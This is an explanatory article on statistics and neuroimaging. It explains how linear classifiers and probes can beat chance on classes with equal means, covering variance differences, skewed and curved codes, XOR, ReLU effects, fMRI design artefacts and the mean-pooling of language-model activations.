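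A linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to maximise the margin between the classes, reached 55% on the same kind of data. Görgen and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy to the wider spread of its boundaries, which more often lay away from the centre.

### How dimensions and training patterns trade off

The effect grows and becomes more consistent with more voxels. Suppose d voxels have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 2 for B, and let **a** and **b** be the estimated class means, measured from the true common mean. Each coordinate has a variance of 1/n in **a** and 4/n in **b**, so when d is large their squared lengths are close to d/n and 4d/n. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the squared length of **b** − **a** is close to the sum, 5d/n.

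The boundary passes through the midpoint (**a** + **b**)/2, at right angles to **b** − **a**. Its distance from the true centre is therefore

½(**a** + **b**)·(**b** − **a**) / |**b** − **a**| = (|**b**|² − |**a**|²) / (2|**b** − **a**|) ≈ (3d/n) / (2√(5d/n)) ≈ 0.67·√(d/n).

For other standard deviations, sB² − sA² replaces the 3 and sA² + sB² replaces the 5. New patterns still have standard deviations of 1 and 2 along the direction **b** − **a**, so this distance can go straight into the fixed-threshold formula. For 400 voxels the results are:

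| Training patterns per class | d/n | Distance from centre | A correct | B correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 55.3% | 47.3% | 51.3% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 63.1% | 43.3% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.67 | 74.9% | 36.9% | 55.9% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.34 | 91.0% | 25.1% | 58.1% |
| 20 | 20 | 3.00 | 99.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |

With 100 training patterns per class, the boundary falls almost exactly at the best threshold, 1.36, although the training procedure is not designed to find it. With 20, the boundary lies beyond that threshold, and the classifier assigns nearly everything to A. With more than 100, it moves back towards the centre, and accuracy slowly tends to 50% as n grows with d fixed. Even with 10,000 training patterns per class, accuracy is 51.3%, enough to distinguish from chance with a test set of the same size.

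Training sets that give a below-chance rule also become rare as the number of voxels grows. The centre is on A's side in 70% of training sets with one voxel, 80% with two, and practically all with 400.

The table assumes that noise is independent across voxels. If voxels share noise and B's covariance matrix is a multiple of A's, the same formula holds with d replaced by a smaller, effective number of dimensions. This number is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues (the variances along uncorrelated directions), divided by the sum of their squares. If 400 correlated voxels have 40 effective dimensions, then with 100 training patterns per class, d/n is 0.4 instead of 4 and accuracy is about 54%.

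### What the choice of classifier changes

When voxels greatly outnumber training patterns, an SVM behaves much like the nearest-centroid rule. Nakayama, Yata and Aoshima (2017), in *Support vector machine and its bias correction in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings*, show that every training pattern then has nearly the same influence as the others in its class. The weights therefore point along the difference between the estimated means, and the threshold shifts by an amount that depends on

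tr(Σ₁)/n₁ − tr(Σ₂)/n₂,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of a class's voxel variances and n is its number of training patterns. In the worked case this term has a size of 3d/n, the same quantity as in the derivation above. Their proof assumes a real mean difference that is large relative to the noise, so it does not itself cover equal means, but the shift does not depend on the mean difference.

The same shift can hide a real difference between the class means. Nakayama and colleagues prove that if the shift exceeds the squared distance between the true means, the SVM assigns practically every new pattern to one class as the number of dimensions grows, and balanced accuracy falls to 50%. Chan and Hall (2009), in *Scale adjustments for classifiers in high-dimensional, low sample size settings*, had already warned that differences in scale can mask differences in location. They found that correcting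 for scale in SVMs and centroid classifiers matters mainly when training samples are small, as expected from the √(d/n) formula.

Unequal numbers of training patterns also shift the boundary. In one simulation by Nakayama and colleagues, the classes had identical covariances but 6 and 14 training patterns, and the smaller class had the higher error rate. Unequal numbers alone cannot raise balanced accuracy above chance, because every boundary gives 50% when the two classes have the same distribution. Nakayama and colleagues correct for both causes by estimating the shift from the training data and subtracting it. With equal means and many voxels, this correction would move the boundary back near the true centre and bring accuracy back to about 50%.

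Regularisation, which penalises large weights, does not protect against this, even though the ideal logistic solution has zero weights. Shrinking the weights and the intercept together leaves the boundary where it was. Under a heavy penalty on the weights alone, all of a logistic probe's scores are close to zero, where the logistic curve is almost straight. The weights then become proportional to the difference between the estimated means, and the boundary passes through the overall training mean. With classes of equal size, this is the nearest-centroid rule, so the accuracies in the table apply, even though every predicted probability is close to ½ and the log loss is almost the same as for a constant prediction. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) contains a similar result for SVMs: with balanced classes and a strong enough penalty,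 the weights point exactly along the difference between the estimated means.

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the estimated mean difference by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. In *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers*, Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues (2021) describe a family of classifiers, controlled by a single number, that runs from this method to the nearest-centroid rule. Their derivation assumes that the classes have the same covariance matrix, which lets them split a classifier's score into information, which comes from the mean difference, and noise, which is the same for both classes. If the covariances differ, the "noise" also carries information about the class, and this is the information a classifier uses when the means are equal. For the independent voxels of the table, discriminant analysis uses it less than the nearest-centroid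 rule does, because errors in the estimated covariance matrix turn the weights away from the line between the estimated means and so bring the boundary closer to the true centre.

The choice of intercept matters more than any of these differences, because it determines whether the effect disappears with more data. Niyazi and colleagues note that one way to improve a linear classifier is to keep its weights and choose the intercept that gives the fewest training errors. This minimises errors directly, so the theorem about convex losses no longer applies. In the worked case, any nonzero weights with a well-tuned intercept give 58.1%, and more training data only makes the estimate of the best threshold more precise.

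Subtracting the overall training mean and fitting without an intercept does not remove the effect. When the classes are the same size, the overall mean is the midpoint between the two estimated means, and the nearest-centroid boundary already passes through it. A centre estimated from a much larger set of patterns would work better, and those patterns would not need labels, since both classes have the same true mean.

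## Other nonlinear structure that a linear classifier can read

A linear classifier can use nonlinear features other than a difference in variance. It can separate skewed classes almost perfectly even when their means are equal. In other cases, a nonlinear code makes the class means differ.

### Skewed and mixed classes

Suppose a voxel's response to class A is always 0, while its response to class B is −1 on 99% of trials and +99 on the other 1%. The mean response to B is 0.99·(−1) + 0.01·99 = 0, the same as for A. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies all of A and 99% of B correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 99.5%. More generally, if the response to B is −1 with probability 1 − p and (1 − p)/p with probability p, the means are equal and balanced accuracy is 1 − p/2, which approaches 100% as the large responses become rarer and larger.

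Using the ROC area doesn't avoid this problem, because the classes are not symmetric. A random member of A scores above a random member of B 99% of the time, so the area is 0.99.

Training can find the good threshold because small samples often miss the rare responses. With 100 training trials per class, the probability that no B trial gives +99 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimated mean of B is then −1, and a nearest-centroid classifier puts its boundary at −0.5. Another 37% of training sets contain exactly one +99 response, so both estimated means are 0 and the classifier performs at chance. With two or more +99 responses, the boundary lies above 0 and balanced accuracy is 50.5%. Mean balanced accuracy over all training sets is about 68%.

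The same accident can mislead a researcher who compares the means directly. In 37% of experiments with 100 trials per class, every response to A would be 0 and every response to B would be −1, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the means differ. The researcher would be right that B usually lowers the response, since the medians differ, and wrong only about the mean.

Classes can also be asymmetric because each is a mixture of subgroups. He et al. study this problem in chest X-rays, where patients with a chest tube are much more likely than others to have a collapsed lung. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and 20% of patients without a tube do. Suppose also that an image feature is 0 for a patient with neither, that a collapsed lung lowers it by 5, and that a tube raises it by 3. Among patients with a tube, the feature is then −2 for 80% and 3 for 20%.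 Among patients without a tube, it is 0 for 80% and −5 for 20%, so the average is −1 in both groups.

The rule "tube if the value is below −1" classifies about 80% of each group correctly, which is more than the 75% limit for symmetric classes. It works by detecting the collapsed lung, even though the tube itself raises the value. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the means with and without a tube differ by 3, and a threshold separates the two groups perfectly. This difference in means disappears when the diagnoses are pooled.

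He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the two variables are associated. No transformation of the data can equalise the tube and no-tube means both overall and within each diagnosis, unless it also removes all linear information about the diagnosis. In their X-ray data, tube status was still detectable within each diagnosis after they applied LEACE, which equalises the overall means.

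### Circles and other curved codes

If two voxels respond to motion in direction θ with cos θ and sin θ, the patterns for all directions form a circle. A line through the centre perfectly separates the directions between 0° and 180° from those between 180° and 360°. The class means differ because the second voxel averages 2/π ≈ 0.64 over the first half of the circle and −0.64 over the second.

However, no single direction in the space of patterns encodes the angle. Any weighted sum of the two voxels rises and falls as the angle goes through a full circle, so it has the same value at two different angles. For example, sin θ is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°. Sin θ also changes unevenly, by 0.17 between 0° and 10° but by only 0.015 between 80° and 90°. A linear regression would still predict the angle much better than chance. For angles spread evenly between −180° and 180°, the best linear prediction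 of θ explains 6/π², or 61%, of its variance.

Other ways of dividing the same circle leave the class means equal. If class A consists of the quarters centred on 0° and 180°, and class B of the quarters centred on 90° and 270°, both means are at the centre. The best line cuts off one quarter and reaches 75% accuracy, but a quadratic classifier can separate the classes perfectly.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extended this to classes that alternate more often around the circle. When each class occupied N separate stretches of the circle, classifiers built from polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance for every N from 2 to 8, while those of degree N were 98.5–99.5% accurate. Degree N − 1 is too low because a polynomial of that degree can change sign at most 2(N − 1) times around a circle, and the class changes 2N times.

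In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in calendar order. To test whether models use the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

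A circle can also exist without being useful. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, one more than expected from guessing.

Engels and colleagues consider these features linear in one sense, because each lies in a plane within the activation space, but nonlinear in another, because the plane has two dimensions rather than one. Two linear regressions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, can recover the point on the circle, but computing the angle from those two numbers takes a nonlinear step.

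Engels and colleagues also thought that the weekday circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a different direction, which separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

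The time-of-day results are the stronger part of this evidence. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity to small changes reliably identifies the states a model uses.

If the seven days lie at the corners of a heptagon, a line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a separate linear classifier for each day could be perfect. This holds whether or not the circle is continuous. There would also be a real difference between each day's mean and the mean of the other six. But if the days lay in order along a straight line, no single threshold could separate the fourth day from the three on each side of it. Perfect linear decoding of every day against the rest would therefore be evidence against a one-dimensional code.

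Lee and colleagues' survey lists other curved codes, including spirals for numbers and for the elements of the periodic table. In a GRU, an older type of network, the codes for a word's position in the text are concentric, so the distance from the centre matters. Classes with concentric codes can have equal means and still be linearly decodable above chance. If one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre, a line that just touches the inner circle classifies all of the first class and a third of the second correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 66.7%.

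### Combinations of variables in wide codes

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no variables, a and b, is true when exactly one of them is true. If one voxel's response equals a and another's equals b, the four possible patterns are the corners of a square. XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two classes have the same mean, (½, ½). A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, which is again 75%.

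Now add a third unit that responds only when a and b are both true, so that its response is the product ab. The weighted sum

a + b − 2ab

equals 1 when XOR is true and 0 when it is false, so a linear classifier can now be perfect. A mean difference has also appeared, because the third unit averages 0 when XOR is true and ½ when it is false. The multiplication that made this possible took place before the classifier received the data.

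Lee and Kondor tested the case without the third unit by using a random linear map to place the four combinations in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, and a quadratic probe had 100%. A linear rule could have reached 75%, but training did not produce one, as expected when it minimises a convex loss and the class means are equal.

The extra unit works because it adds a dimension. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing a set of patterns into two classes a linear classifier can achieve. For N patterns in d dimensions, the number is

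2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula assumes that the patterns are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three of them lie on a line. For four patterns in two dimensions it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible divisions, and for the corners of a square the two missing ones are XOR and its opposite. In three dimensions it gives all 16.

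With more patterns, the share of possible divisions that a linear classifier can achieve rises abruptly as dimensions are added. For 100 patterns, it can achieve about 3.5% of them in 40 dimensions, about 99% in 60, and all of them in 99 or more. So in a wide enough code, we should expect a linear classifier to be able to separate two particular groups of patterns, and we learn little about those groups when it can.

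Cover's formula applies to fitting a given set of patterns. If the patterns are single noisy trials, the noise alone can supply the dimensions needed to separate them, and the fitted rule will fail on new trials. The rule can also work on new trials if those dimensions come from the average patterns of the experimental conditions, because the averages stay the same.

Neuroscientists have used this idea to explain the responses of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" in 2013 for neurons there that respond to combinations of variables. If a population already contains one neuron for a and another for b, adding a neuron that responds to their product adds a dimension, but adding one that responds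 to a weighted sum of them does not, because its response follows from theirs. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reports that Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task and showed that nonlinear mixing gives the population code a higher dimensionality. The number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with that dimensionality, so a downstream neuron could learn many different rules from the same population by changing its weights.

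In such a population, the neurons' nonlinear responses make linear decoding possible. Accurate linear decoding of a combination such as XOR is therefore evidence that some earlier step was nonlinear.

Flexible readout may not be why brains have mixed selectivity. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also protect information from noise, whether or not the readout is linear. If so, mixed selectivity should also appear where it would not help a linear readout with any task. Mixed selectivity is also easy to produce. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a simulated reservoir network had it. Such networks usually have random, fixed internal connections, and only the readout is trained.

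### The debate over XORs in language models

In a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks asked whether language models make XORs linearly readable even when the models have no apparent use for them. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about cities, each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:", half of them containing the word "not". Linear probes classified held-out statements almost perfectly by whether they contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not".

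In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probes did no better than the 75% accuracy that a rule can get by detecting "Alice" or "not". The extra accuracy in the real model therefore depended on what the model had learned.

Others found weaker effects. One commenter tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of a product review in a different model. Probes for the separate variables were more than 90% accurate, but probes for the XOR reached 75% at most, which they could have done by learning the simpler "or" rule. Another commenter, using the much smaller Pythia-70m, found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and only at one point in training.

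One explanation from the discussion is that a model computes a slightly differently when b is also present. Suppose that the average activation is

a**u** + b**v** + ab**r**,

where **u** and **v** are the directions for the two variables and **r** is a small interaction. The average is (**u** + **v**)/2 when XOR is true and (**u** + **v** + **r**)/2 when it is false, so the means differ by **r**/2. If **r** points out of the plane of **u** and **v**, and the noise in that direction is small enough, a probe can read XOR almost perfectly even when **r** is tiny compared with **u** and **v**. This fits Marks's observation that the XOR was visible only in directions with much less variation than those of the separate variables. High accuracy would then be a sign of low noise, and would not mean that the model had devoted much of its activity to the XOR.

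Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, shows how a single layer can make many such combinations readable at once. Newgas trained a small network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which were on at a time, to compute whether both members of each possible pair were on. The network had 1,000 hidden units with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Instead of handling separate pairs, each unit gave every input a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fell into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The groups' average responses differed enough that a weighted sum of them could give any function of the two inputs, including XOR, even though the network had learned only the "and" function.

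Marks worried that this could make probes fail on new data. If a researcher trains a probe for input a on data in which b is always false, a XOR b is identical to a, so the probe may learn either. When b is true, the two are opposites, and a probe that had learned XOR would be wrong every time. Newgas answers that reading XOR usually takes larger weights. With the group responses in Newgas's example, the weight vector for XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would favour the single input. This makes the failure less likely but still possible, because a probe can learn a mixture of the two.

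When XOR is useful for a network's task, it can go from undetectable to easily readable by a linear probe within a single layer. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports on small transformers that learned a rule based on the XOR of neighbouring cells in a row. Linear probes for the XOR were at chance after the first layer and 98.4% accurate after the second. A researcher who probed only the first layer would have concluded that the XOR was absent or nonlinear, even though it was linearly decodable one layer later.

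### Rectification

The verdict can change within a single layer. A ReLU turns a difference in variance into a difference in means. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the ReLU sets the negative half of the values to zero, and the average of the result is

s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40·s.

For classes with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the means are both 0 before the ReLU and about 0.40 and 0.80 after it.

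The change in the means does not by itself make the classes easier to separate. With one unit, the best threshold is still 1.36 and balanced accuracy still 58.1%, because the ReLU leaves values above zero unchanged. If a second ReLU unit receives −x, it is active when x is negative, and the two units sum to the absolute value of x. A linear classifier that reads both units can therefore put a boundary on each side of the narrow class and reach 66.1%, the best possible accuracy for one voxel.

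The gain is much larger with many voxels. If 100 voxels have independent noise and each feeds one ReLU unit, the sum of the units' responses averages about 40 for the narrow class and 80 for the wide class, with standard deviations of about 6 and 12. A threshold of 53 classifies about 99% of each class correctly. Before the ReLU, no linear classifier could exceed 58.1% accuracy.

A researcher would find a large mean difference in the units' outputs that holds up on new data, but none in their inputs. The same could happen with a neuron, since its firing rate cannot fall below zero while its input can vary in both directions. A mean difference in firing rates therefore does not show that the mean input differed.

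Other nonlinear changes of scale have similar effects. In the skewed example, reducing every response above 1 to 1 would turn the rare +99 into +1 and lower the mean of B from 0 to −0.98. The threshold at −0.5 would still classify the same trials correctly, but the means would now differ.

Multiplying every pattern by an invertible matrix and adding a constant vector does not change whether two classes have the same mean, because it transforms the class means in the same way. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, two language models that always give the same outputs have final-layer activations related by this kind of transformation. Two classes therefore have equal means in one model's final layer exactly when they do in the other's. The proof does not extend to earlier layers, where Lee and Kondor expect that the relation between such models may be more complicated.

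### When a real mean difference comes from a nonlinear code

Even where the means differ, the code may be nonlinear. Suppose two voxels respond to a dim, a medium and a bright light with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which lie on a half-circle. A linear classifier trained on the dim and bright lights would separate them perfectly, using the difference between their means. But in a linear code, the pattern for the medium light would be halfway between the other two, at (0, 0), rather than at (0, 1).

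The classifier's scores would not reveal the curve, because the classifier uses only the first voxel, which responds with 1, 0 and −1, as it would in a linear code. The curve shows up only in the second voxel, which the classifier ignores, or at other brightness levels. If the patterns are evenly spaced along the half-circle, a light halfway between dim and medium would give the first voxel a response of 0.71, whereas a linear code would give 0.5. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes the general case, in which a probe accurately reads a variable from a small, flat part of a mostly curved code.

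*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) shows how little we can infer from a probe's accuracy about the shape of such a code. The researchers trained small transformers to do division in modular arithmetic, where there are 97 numbers and counting past the last one returns to the first. The networks produced their answers through a nonlinear output stage and were about 95% accurate. In some runs, a linear probe of the same activations reached only about 20%, which the researchers count as a failure even though guessing would give about 1%. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded because, as with the weekdays, a line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest.

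## Variance differences created by the design or the dataset

A linear classifier can beat chance because of how researchers collected and averaged the data, even when the brain or network responds to the two classes identically. Researchers should check this explanation first, because they don't need to know how the brain or network encodes the classes and can do most of the check before collecting real data.

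### How averaging makes one class more variable

Researchers often average several trials to reduce noise before training a classifier. If every trial has the same expected response and independent noise with variance σ², the average of k trials has the same expected response and variance σ²/k. Averaging 12 trials for one class and 3 for the other gives variances of σ²/12 and σ²/3. The class means are equal, but one standard deviation is twice the other, as in the worked case where the best linear rule is 58.1% accurate. Collecting more data in the same proportions, such as 120 trials and 30, doesn't change this ratio.

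The ratio is smaller if trials share noise. When the noise in any two trials of a class has a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.175σ² for 12 trials and 0.4σ² for 3, and the ratio of the standard deviations falls to 1.5.

Conditions with equal trial counts can still differ in variance. In fMRI, the blood response to one event lasts many seconds and overlaps with the response to the next, so researchers usually estimate each condition's response by regression. They predict the time course each condition would produce, called its regressor, and find the combination of regressors that best fits a voxel's signal. As Hebart and Baker explain, a regressor that resembles another one gives a more variable estimate. If r is its correlation with the best-fitting combination of the other regressors, the variance of the estimate is proportional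 to 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.87 roughly quadruples the variance and doubles the standard deviation. One condition's estimate can become more variable than the other's in this way if a button press follows that condition more often, or if a cue precedes it more often.

### The button-press study

Görgen and colleagues illustrated the problem with fMRI data from an unpublished study on how the brain represents rules. Seventeen people responded to visual stimuli by pressing a button with the left or right index finger, making 12 left and 3 right presses in each of six runs. The aim was to find brain regions that carry information about which finger the person used.

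Many classifiers perform badly when one class has far more training patterns than the other. To prevent this, the analysis reduced the presses of each hand to one estimated pattern per run, separately for each of 16 two-second periods after the press. This gave the classifier six left and six right patterns for each period. A linear SVM trained on five runs predicted the hand in the sixth, using small groups of neighbouring voxels from all over the brain. A t-test compared the 17 people's accuracies with 50%.

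Accuracy was significantly above chance in large regions across the entire brain, even in the first two seconds after the press. Significant results should have appeared mainly in regions involved in movement, and no earlier than four seconds after the press, because the blood response is slow. Every voxel is noisy at all times, so averaging fewer presses for the right hand makes its patterns more variable everywhere.

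Görgen and colleagues then replaced the brain data with random numbers drawn from the same normal distribution for both hands. They put 10,000 such datasets through the same averaging, classification and t-test. At a 5% significance level, the test should have reported an effect in about 5% of these datasets, but it did so in 33%. When they averaged equal numbers of left and right presses, the rate fell to 5.4%. In the real data, the same change removed every significant result from the first two seconds, and the results at four to six seconds were now in motor and sensory regions. They also tried every combination of 3, 6 and 12 presses per hand, and equal numbers always solved the problem, so the correction had not worked merely by leaving too few trials to detect anything.

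Adding participants makes the problem worse, because a larger group lets the t-test detect a smaller bias. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed across people, a bias that produces 33% false positives with 17 participants would produce about 54% with 34 participants and 80% with 68.

The 33% figure may also be too low for real groups of voxels, because each simulated dataset had only one number per trial and the effect grows with the number of voxels. The approximate formula for the nearest-centroid rule gives an accuracy of about 57% on pure noise with 20 independent voxels and five training patterns per class. Görgen and colleagues advise giving simulated data the same effective number of dimensions as the real data.

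Unequal averaging can also mislead analyses that don't use a classifier. Nili and colleagues examine the exemplar discriminability index, the average distance between patterns for different stimuli minus the average distance between repeated patterns for the same stimulus. Suppose stimulus A always produces the mean pattern, and the patterns for stimulus B scatter around the same mean with a variance of 1 in each of many voxels. If distance is the root-mean-square difference across voxels, two A patterns are 0 apart, two B patterns are about 1.41 apart, and an A pattern and a B pattern are about 1 apart. The index is 1 − (0 + 1.41)/2 ≈ 0.29, although the means are identical. Nili and colleagues conclude that neither this index nor a linear decoder is appropriate for unbalanced designs, because the researcher has put the information about the conditions into the data.

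### Running the same analysis on other data

Görgen and colleagues call their procedure the same analysis approach. The researcher keeps the analysis unchanged and applies it to data for which the correct result is clear in advance:

1. Replace each trial's measurement with its condition label, coded as a number. Accuracy should be 100%. If it isn't, the analysis could not detect even a perfect effect.
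2. Replace the measurement with other design variables, such as the trial's position in the run. Accuracy should be at chance.
3. Replace it with control measurements, such as reaction times or estimates of head motion. Above-chance accuracy means that these could explain the main result.
4. Replace it with random numbers, thousands of times. The final statistical test should report an effect in about 5% of the datasets.
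5. If a check fails, change the design or the analysis, for example by equalising the trial counts, and repeat the checks.

In the button-press example, the failure on random numbers was the most useful clue. Random numbers have no relation to any stimulus or response, so the fault had to lie in the structure of the design or in the analysis, and the unequal trial counts were the obvious candidate. Görgen and colleagues warn that the procedure does not identify the cause by itself and may miss some problems. Because a few checks will fail by chance when many are run, they suggest keeping the usual significance level for the confounds a researcher has most reason to suspect and using a stricter one for the rest.

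The simulation has to begin before the step that might create the variance difference. Görgen and colleagues generated a random number for each trial and averaged these numbers within runs, so their simulation could detect unequal trial counts but not the unequal variances that come from overlapping regressors. To detect those, a researcher would have to generate a random time series for each voxel and run the actual regression on it.

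A permutation test, which shuffles the class labels many times to estimate chance accuracy, is not a safe substitute. Hebart and Baker caution that permutation cannot easily deal with confounds. Shuffling the labels of the run averages mixes 12-trial and 3-trial averages within each class. This removes the variance difference between the classes, so the estimated chance level is 50% and the test wrongly confirms the effect. A better method is to shuffle the labels of single trials within each run and then average 12 trials for one class and 3 for the other. This keeps the variance difference and gives a realistic chance level, provided that the trials in a run are interchangeable.

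The simplest way to balance the classes is to discard trials from the larger one, but this reduces precision. Using only 3 of the 12 left presses raises the variance of the estimated difference between the hands from σ²(1/12 + 1/3) to σ²(1/3 + 1/3), so its standard error grows by 26%. Alternatively, the researcher can split the 12 presses into four groups of 3 and average each group, which uses all the data and gives both classes the same variance. The classes then have different numbers of patterns, but that alone cannot raise balanced accuracy above 50%.

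### Counterbalanced designs and cross-validation

A design that is balanced overall can still be unbalanced within each part of a cross-validation. In another example from Görgen and colleagues, each of four runs has one trial of condition A and one of condition B. To keep trial order from affecting the comparison, the design is counterbalanced, with A first in runs 1 and 2 and B first in runs 3 and 4. Suppose the conditions have no effect, but a voxel's response is always 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second. The responses to A are then 10, 10, 20 and 20, and those to B are 20, 20, 10 and 10. Both average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference.

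Leave-one-run-out cross-validation instead gives an accuracy of 0%. When run 1 is the test run, A averages 16.7 in the other three runs and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns to label the higher response as A. In run 1 the higher response is B, so the classifier gets both trials wrong. The same happens with every other run, because leaving out one run always leaves a majority of runs with the opposite order.

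A conventional control analysis would not detect the cause. If reaction times also depended only on trial order, a t-test on them would show no difference between A and B, and the researcher might conclude that order was harmless. Running the cross-validated classifier on the reaction times or the trial numbers gives 0% again, which points to trial order as the cause.

The same trap affects cross-validated distances, which estimate the squared difference between the class means. When run 1 is the test run, A minus B is +3.3 in the training runs and −10 in the test run, so their product is −33, although the true squared distance is zero. More generally, if D is the true difference between the conditions and t is the effect of trial order, a counterbalanced design with n runs gives an expected estimate of

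D² − t²/(n − 1).

With four runs and an order effect of 10, the estimate is negative on average whenever the true difference is smaller than 5.8. With 20 runs, that threshold falls to 2.3.

Choosing the order at random in each run removes the bias on average but not in any single experiment. With four runs and no true effect, accuracy is 0% in three-eighths of experiments, 75% in half and 100% in the remaining eighth. A better solution is to keep the counterbalanced design and leave out two runs at a time, one with each order. The training runs are then counterbalanced too, and accuracy is 50% in every experiment.

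Görgen and colleagues confirmed this with the fMRI data from the button-press example. A classifier could distinguish first trials from second trials, so order affected the signal. When they assigned the two trials of each run to made-up conditions in counterbalanced order, leave-one-run-out accuracy was significantly below chance. Counterbalancing the training runs as well removed the bias.

### Signal, confound or artefact

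The variance difference in the button-press example is an artefact, because the analysis created it. Other variance differences are already present in the measurements, and balancing the trial counts does not remove them. They may still be unrelated to how the brain represents the variable.

Suppose that people move their heads more in one condition than in the other. The patterns in that condition will be more variable, and a linear classifier may be able to use this. Running the same classifier on the head-motion estimates could reveal the problem. Running it on random numbers would not, because the problem comes from the participants and not from the design. A t-test on head position would also miss it if people moved equally often in each direction, since the average position would be the same in both conditions. Görgen and colleagues also suggest testing whether the accuracy from a control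 measurement correlates with the accuracy of the main analysis. A correlation is strong evidence of a confound, but its absence does not rule one out. Repeating this test in each brain region can reveal a confound that affects only some regions.

Hebart and Baker argue that a variance difference can also carry real information about the brain. If neural activity varies more in one condition, the difference may reflect a processing strategy, and another brain region could in principle use it. An analysis that compares only means would miss this difference. They point to a growing literature on neural variability. In that literature, Churchland and colleagues reported in 2010 that variability falls in many parts of the cortex when a stimulus appears.

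To make this case, a researcher has to show that the variability comes from neurons and depends on the variable of interest rather than on something correlated with it. Hebart and Baker expect this to be difficult in an ordinary fMRI decoding study, because head motion, heartbeat and breathing also change how voxels vary together. The source of the variability matters less when the only goal is prediction, as in the 2006 film-rating competition.

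### Averaging over the tokens of a text

Probes of language models can have the same problem when texts differ in length. A language model computes a vector of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). A common way to classify a whole text is the mean-pooled linear probe, one of the baselines in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). It takes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages the results over the text. Because the weighted sum is linear, this is the same as applying the weights to the average activation vector.

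Suppose a researcher tests whether a model represents politeness by training a nearest-centroid probe on activations averaged over each request's tokens. The polite requests have 12 tokens and the blunt ones have 3. Suppose also that politeness has no effect on the activations, and that activations vary independently from token to token. The averages then have the same mean in both classes, but their standard deviation in every direction is twice as large for blunt requests. With 4,096 independent units and 1,000 training requests per class, the probe would be about 58% accurate. It would be just as accurate on new requests, provided the polite ones were still longer.

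Tokens in the same text share a topic and a context, so their activations are not independent. If the correlation between any two tokens is 0.3, the ratio of the standard deviations is 1.22 instead of 2, and the best linear rule is 52.4% accurate. With 10,000 test texts, that accuracy would still be almost five standard errors above chance.

To check for this, the researcher can replace each token's activations with a random vector, keep the text lengths unchanged, and train and test the same kind of probe. If its accuracy is reliably above 50%, the difference in length is enough to produce above-chance decoding. The researcher can also test the original probe on polite and blunt requests of equal length. If it worked only because of the variance difference, its balanced accuracy will fall to about 50%.

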